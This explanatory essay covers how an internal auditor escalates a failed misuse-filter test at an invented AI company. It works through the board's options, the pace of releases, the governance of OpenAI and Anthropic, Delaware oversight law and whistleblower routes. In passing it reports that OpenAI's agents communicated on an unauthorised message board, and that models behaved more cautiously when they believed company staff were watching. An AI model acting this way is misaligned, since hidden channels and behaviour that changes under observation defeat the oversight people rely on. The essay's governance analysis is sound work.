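The memo should give the raw count as well as the percentage. Under the IIA's guidance, a complete communication lets readers reach the auditor's conclusion themselves. Directors who see only "4%" can't tell whether it came from 25 attempts or 25,000. The memo should also include the owner's point about the single trick, which the directors will hear from the chief executive anyway, and ask for a call by a particular day.

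### What the delay costs

The filter blocks 960 misuse attempts a day. If it misses 4%, users are making about 1,000 attempts, and about 40 succeed. The company can count the attempts it blocks but can only estimate the ones it misses.

By the evening of 8 June, the model has been on sale for six days and about 240 attempts have succeeded. If the directors hold a special call within two days, another 80 succeed before the call. If they wait 45 days for the scheduled meeting, another 1,800 do, with a plausible range of about 900 to 3,500. Even the low end of that range is many times the 80 expected before a special call.

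Some of these successes would have happened even with a filter that met the directors' limit. At a 1% miss rate, 10 attempts a day would get through, so the excess is 30 a day, or 60 over two days and 1,350 over 45. Not every success leads to a break-in, and ordinary users may succeed less often than the testers. The auditor should mention these points, but they don't make a 45-day wait look reasonable.

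Standard 11.5 doesn't pause the release in the meantime. When the directors discuss the exception on 23 July, 51 of its 60 days will have passed.

The rule doesn't require the auditor to wait for the launch, however, because management accepts the risk when it decides to release the model. If the chief executive signed the decision on Friday 29 May and the auditor saw it that day, the auditor would have three working days to reach the directors before the launch. Escalating before release matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run a copy. The company can't recall those copies, so an escalation that starts after publication can improve only the next release.

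### The directors' choices

Suppose the directors hold the call on 10 June. They can halt the release, restrict it, accept the risk until a set date or change the limit. The table shows what each choice would mean for the 52 days left before the promised fix, assuming vetted customers would make 50 misuse attempts a day.

| Choice | Successful attempts, 11 June to 1 August | What happens on 2 August |
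|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | 0 | The company can relaunch if the fix passes the test |
| Restrict it to vetted customers | About 100 | The company can reopen sales if the fix passes |
| Accept the risk until 2 August | About 2,080 | The exception ends |
| Raise the limit to 5% | About 2,080 | The company no longer has to fix the filter |

Halting is the safest choice for outsiders but the hardest on customers who use the model for ordinary work. A company can halt a model that runs on its own computers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all customers soon after launch because the US government had barred foreigners from using it, and restored access on 1 July. A company can also hold back models it hasn't released yet. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of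 new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

One way to restrict a release is to send queries on some topics to an older, less capable model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8 when it launched Fable 5. This would help the invented company only if it sent a broad class of questions to the older model, such as everything about network security. If it relied on the faulty filter to pick out the dangerous requests, the filter would miss the same 4%.

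If the directors accept the risk until 2 August, they should also decide what happens if the fix is late. A sensible default would be to restrict the release automatically on that date, because otherwise the chief executive only has to ask for another month.

The directors can also change the limit, since they set it. But a new limit would apply to every later model, and a limit of 5% might not cover this model, since the plausible range reaches 7.7%. The next section discusses whether an AI company's directors could enforce any of these choices.

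### Releases come faster than audits

The steps so far assume a helpful tester. Without one, the auditor would depend on the audit plan, which can't keep up with the pace of releases. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 24 flagship models released by seven large developers in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 rate is about one every eight days across the seven, or one every eight weeks per company.

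A company releasing at that pace would put out six or seven flagship models between one annual audit and the next. Google has recently been much faster: Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google may well not keep that up, but if it did, it would release about 30 models a year. An annual audit could still review every release since the previous audit, but it would find most of the problems after customers had been using the model for months.

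The sixty days promised for the fix are slightly longer than the average gap between flagship releases, so the company might also launch its next model with the same faulty filter.

The IIA requires chief audit executives to reassess their organisation's risks at least once a year, and suggests that fast-changing organisations may need to update their audit plans as often as monthly. But the board has to approve significant changes to the plan, so a monthly update may have to wait for a quarterly meeting. Auditing each release in full would be impractical. Gomez and colleagues point out that formal audits often take several weeks, and that repeated audits take safety staff and engineers away from their main work.

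### Shortening the delay

The easiest remedy is to give the auditor ongoing access to release records, so that every test report and signed decision reaches the audit team automatically. The IIA's guidance says chief audit executives should be included in the channels that report major developments and planned activities. A simple program could compare each test result with the limit and alert the auditor within minutes. This would be a small example of what Gomez and colleagues call continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time instead of once a year. They warn that someone then has to check the software as well.

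Release records can be dangerous if they leak. The invented company's test report contains eight requests that get past its filter. Gomez and her colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access depending on how sensitive the material is. The audit team could receive the count and the signatures, while the chief audit executive could read the eight requests on a secured computer if necessary.

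The auditor and the directors can also agree in advance on what triggers a call. For a numerical limit, small differences in wording matter.

| Trigger | 8 misses in 200 | 3 misses in 200 | No misses in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 1% | Call | No call | No call |
| The measured rate is above 1% | Call | Call | No call |
| Any part of the interval is above 1% | Call | Call | Call |

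The middle version is probably best for most companies. It needs no statistics, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether 3 in 200 is a breach before speaking to the directors. It would cause some false alarms. A good filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% would trigger a call in about one test in twelve, which the directors could tolerate.

The agreement should also fix the number of attempts, because a company could otherwise avoid the trigger by testing less. A filter that misses 4% of attempts would show no misses in a 20-attempt test about 44% of the time. The agreement could also set deadlines, such as one working day for the release owner, one for senior management and two days for the board.

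Those deadlines only work if a director can always be reached, so the directors could take turns being on call. With six or seven flagship releases a year, and perhaps one in five setting off a trigger, they would get one or two calls a year between them. Telling one director is not the same as telling the board, so the director on call needs the power to convene the others at short notice. The board could also let that director order a temporary restriction until it meets, though directors may be reluctant to give one colleague that much power over a launch.

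### Should the auditor have to approve each release?

All these remedies leave the model on sale while people discuss the problem. If the company couldn't release a model without the auditor's signature, the model in the case with eight misses would never have reached customers, provided the auditor did the job properly. That is a serious argument for requiring the signature when a product can do irreversible harm.

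The objection to a veto is that it would make the auditor part of the decision. The IIA lists auditing an area over which the chief audit executive is "able to exert significant influence" as a possible threat to independence, and a veto over launches is significant influence. If a model the auditor had approved later caused harm, the auditor would have a personal reason not to find fault with the release. The IIA's Standards allow chief audit executives to take on duties outside auditing, but someone else, such as an outside firm reporting to the board, must then audit that work.

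A veto could also make executives feel less responsible. The chief executive could tell the directors that audit had approved the model, and the auditor would in effect be the person who accepted the risk. Executives would also have a reason to pressure the auditor before every launch, not only when a finding was unwelcome.

It would be better for the auditor to sign a narrower statement confirming that the required test took place and the record is complete, and reporting whether the result is above or below the limit. The directors could then adopt a rule that no model with a result above the limit goes on sale until they have answered. The board would impose the hold, and the auditor would only report the fact that triggers it. An outside assessor would still have to check periodically that the auditor's statements were accurate.

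With a director on call, such a hold would cost the company about two days of sales on a disputed release, whereas releasing the model first would result in 80 successful attempts. But the directors would have to answer within those two days. If holds lasted weeks, the executives would soon ask them to raise the limit.

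## What can an AI company's board do with such a report?

The directors of the invented company could halt the release because company law puts them in charge of the business and the chief executive works for them. The same is true at real AI companies, but whether a halt would last depends on who can replace the directors, and the leading developers have unusual arrangements for that.

### OpenAI

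In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), but its control of the company doesn't depend on that stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not oppose the change, the foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them.

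The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the same safety papers as its directors. An auditor's memo to the directors should therefore reach him too.

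The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. Its requests for more data had held up other models too. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes OpenAI holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI presented this as its own choice, so it is little evidence of how the committee uses its power.

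The coalition doubts that a few part-time directors can oversee so much, and it found no public evidence that they have their own staff. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board since May 2026, two months before the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee during those months. An auditor with a duty to escalate would be most useful to the committee in that situation.

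All of the foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical group's assessment. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no shareholder can vote them out.

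### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes how control is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven founders. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. That share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

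The board could stop a release, and the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors.

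The trust can also be overruled. Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

An auditor at Anthropic should take a complaint about the chief executive's decision to the audit committee, because Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq excuses companies with a controlling shareholder from some independence rules, but still requires their audit committees to be independent. The trust elects directors but is not the board, so the auditor could write to the trustees only if the audit charter allowed it.

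### Companies under a founder's control

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and he holds about 60% of the votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes, but neither is chief executive.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who could remove those people |
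|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee, the foundation's board or the company's board | The foundation's board, which also chooses its own members |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust for four directors, and in practice the founders for three |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, voting together |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board | Musk |

If Zuckerberg or Musk had personally approved the model, the auditor would be reporting him to directors he could replace. They could still vote to stop the release, or resign in protest, which he couldn't prevent. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must disclose the disagreement to the SEC within four business days, along with any letter the director wrote about it. Few directors would resign over one model, but an auditor's memo would give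 them something specific to write about.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. All but one of the original directors left.

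Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026, clarified what the directors had known. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, described a pattern of behaviour that included his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

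The episode shows that a board can act on a warning from inside the company. Sutskever, a senior insider, put his concerns in writing, and within weeks the directors had removed Altman without asking any investor. But a board may be unable to make such a decision last. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return, to keep the company from being destroyed.

Fried and Reiter (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they argue that directors accountable only to their mission can do too much as well as too little. The title refers to the ice cream maker, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee what it needed to keep selling indefinitely. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors were similarly counterproductive, since the researchers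 most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start possible competitors. They add that if a cautious board gives up a profitable opportunity, a rival will take it.

That is a good argument against dismissing a chief executive for reasons the board can't explain to the staff, but a much weaker one against delaying one model. An independent review concluded that the 2023 dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, although Fried and Reiter think the board's safety mission played some part. In either case, the directors had no single decision they could point to and reverse. Directors with a report of eight misses in 200 attempts can ask for something narrow and temporary, much as Kolter's committee did. But if the chief executive refuses, they must either back down or dismiss him, and in 2023 the staff determined the outcome of the dismissal.

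### What a written warning changes under Delaware law

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have often ruled on what directors must do with bad news. (SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so these cases would not bind a court there.) The basic duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a health care company whose illegal payments to doctors had cost it around $250 million. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings, or "red flags", that it produces.

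In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this to safety. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received positive test results for the bacteria over several years, but the board's minutes contained no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee, and no rule required managers to tell the directors about such results. The court let the shareholders' suit proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

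The *Boeing* decision of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and its audit committee concentrated on other risks. The judge found that the shareholders had also plausibly alleged that the directors ignored a red flag when they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

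Suppose the invented company is a Delaware corporation. Once the auditor's memo arrives, its directors can no longer truthfully say that nobody told them about the filter. If they never discuss the memo, a shareholder could accuse them of knowingly ignoring a red flag. If they discuss it and decide, with reasons, to accept the risk until 2 August, they have probably met their duty even if the decision turns out badly. The law partly makes up for what Standard 11.5 leaves out by giving the directors a personal reason to answer the memo.

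In a January 2023 decision about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives below the board, and held that they must report red flags in their own area upward. Shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. If the head of safety at an AI company is an officer, hiding a failed filter test from superiors could breach that duty. Whether a chief audit executive counts as an officer depends on the position, but their area arguably includes every safeguard in the company. The shareholders still lost their case against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

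Most such claims fail early. The judge who decided *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they usually also have to show first that the current directors could not fairly decide whether to bring the case.

It is especially hard to sue directors successfully for accepting a legal business risk. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued its directors, saying they had neglected cybersecurity. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the directors had not let the company break the law. A legal model release that harms outsiders looks similar, but a large developer that breaches its own published safety framework also breaks SB 53, California's AI safety law. No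 court has tested this difference yet, but a memo that names the broken rule should worry directors more than one that only calls the model dangerous.

The form of the warning also affects whether shareholders can later inspect it. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited them to formal company records, such as minutes and the papers directors received in connection with decisions they took. A memo for the special call on 10 June would probably qualify. A phone call to one director would leave nothing to inspect, and a memo on which the board never acted might not qualify. The auditor should therefore ask the directors to record a decision, whatever it is.

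Derivative suits against directors come after the harm, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than the people harmed. The suits may still make directors more careful in advance. In a law review article on AI start-ups, Fan and Nguyen propose going further by amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee.

### Does it matter that the company is a public benefit corporation?

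Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic is such a corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore halt a profitable model with less fear of shareholders who wanted the revenue.

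The duty does much less to make directors halt a release. They decide how to weigh the risks against the benefits, and a court will normally accept their decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and are not irrational. Only shareholders can sue over the decision, and they must hold at least 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth, according to the software firm SoftwareSeni. If a criminal used the model to help break into another company's network, that company's owner could not sue this way.

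OpenAI's charter sets a stricter rule. On safety and security matters, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Attorney General obtained the same condition, according to Delaware News (2025). The invented chief executive kept the model on sale because withdrawing it would break promises to customers. At OpenAI, lost revenue could not justify that decision, so an auditor there should record management's reason with particular care.

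### If the board accepts the risk

If the directors hear everything and vote to leave the model on sale until 2 August, the auditor's duty under the audit standards is over. The auditor may still use other routes but, in most cases, doesn't have to.

The newest arrangement places outside evaluators inside the companies. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

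Unlike any auditor, these evaluators can tell the public that a company is taking a risk that breaks no law. A board could also use them before it decides, for instance by asking METR to repeat the filter test. But a requested delay of a few weeks might outlast the whole 60-day exception, and a question outside the agreed scope might never come up.

Critics had raised other doubts in September, when Dario Amodei first proposed the idea. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, called giving evaluators desks alongside employees a "recipe for cultural capture." The comparison with bank examiners is not wholly reassuring either, because the OCC admitted that it acted too slowly at Wells Fargo. The evaluators also face a technical problem, since Transluce found that models behaved slightly more cautiously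 when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees.

An internal auditor may talk to embedded evaluators as far as the company has authorised it. Under the IIA's standards, chief audit executives should coordinate with outside providers of assurance, so the evaluators' agreement with the company could name the auditor as a contact. Without that authority, giving the evaluators a memo the directors had already considered could breach the auditor's contract and the profession's confidentiality rule.

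A dispute at OpenAI shows the danger of sharing information outside the company. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three dispute this, and one says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). Turner, Scorah and Koch campaign for whistleblowers, and the facts remain contested, but no auditor would want to break a company's disclosure rules by accident.

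### Reports to the authorities

The law protects reports to public authorities better than reports to evaluators, but mostly when someone has broken the law or the danger is extreme.

| Route | What an auditor could report | Could an auditor lawfully use it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's internal anonymous channel | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, if their job includes assessing the risk of critical safety incidents |
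| California's Attorney General or a federal authority, under SB 53 | The same | Yes, on the same condition |
| A government agency, under California's general whistleblower law | Any suspected breach of law | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident that has already happened | Yes, since members of the public can report too |
| The SEC | A possible breach of securities law | Yes, with limits on rewards |
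| The European Commission's AI Office | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Yes, with protection that depends on where and for whom they work |

The internal reporting channel adds little at this point, because its reports go to officers and directors who already know. SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing covered staff who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, provided they have reasonable cause for their belief. An auditor who reviews release tests arguably counts as covered, but one who spends most of the year auditing payroll might not.

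California's older whistleblower law avoids that uncertainty because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, even if reporting breaches is part of the employee's job. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so auditors outside California may gain similar ways to report.

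The SEC matters more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. A company that told investors it followed its safety framework while knowingly breaking it might have misled them, and no confidentiality agreement can lawfully stop an employee from telling the SEC. The SEC pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties. Internal auditors can report at any time, but the SEC generally denies them a reward unless 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally, or waiting would risk serious harm to investors. In the invented case, the 120 days would run from 8 June to 6 October, two months after the promised fix.

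A law that only protects people who choose to report may not create the responsibility to disclose that the IIA's confidentiality rule requires. An auditor could conceivably win a retaliation case and still face a complaint to the IIA. Most people would accept that risk if lives were at stake, but they should see their own lawyer first.

Where the 1% limit is written largely determines whether any of these routes is open for the faulty filter. If it is in the company's published framework under SB 53, the directors can't excuse a breach by voting for an exception that the framework doesn't allow. They would have to amend the framework and, if the change was material, publish it with their reasons within 30 days. Until then the auditor has a breach of law to report. If the limit exists only in a board resolution, the directors were free to waive it, and 40 successful attempts a day may fall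 well short of a catastrophic risk. The auditor could then resign or ask the directors to reconsider, but would have no clearly protected way to warn the people whose networks were at risk.
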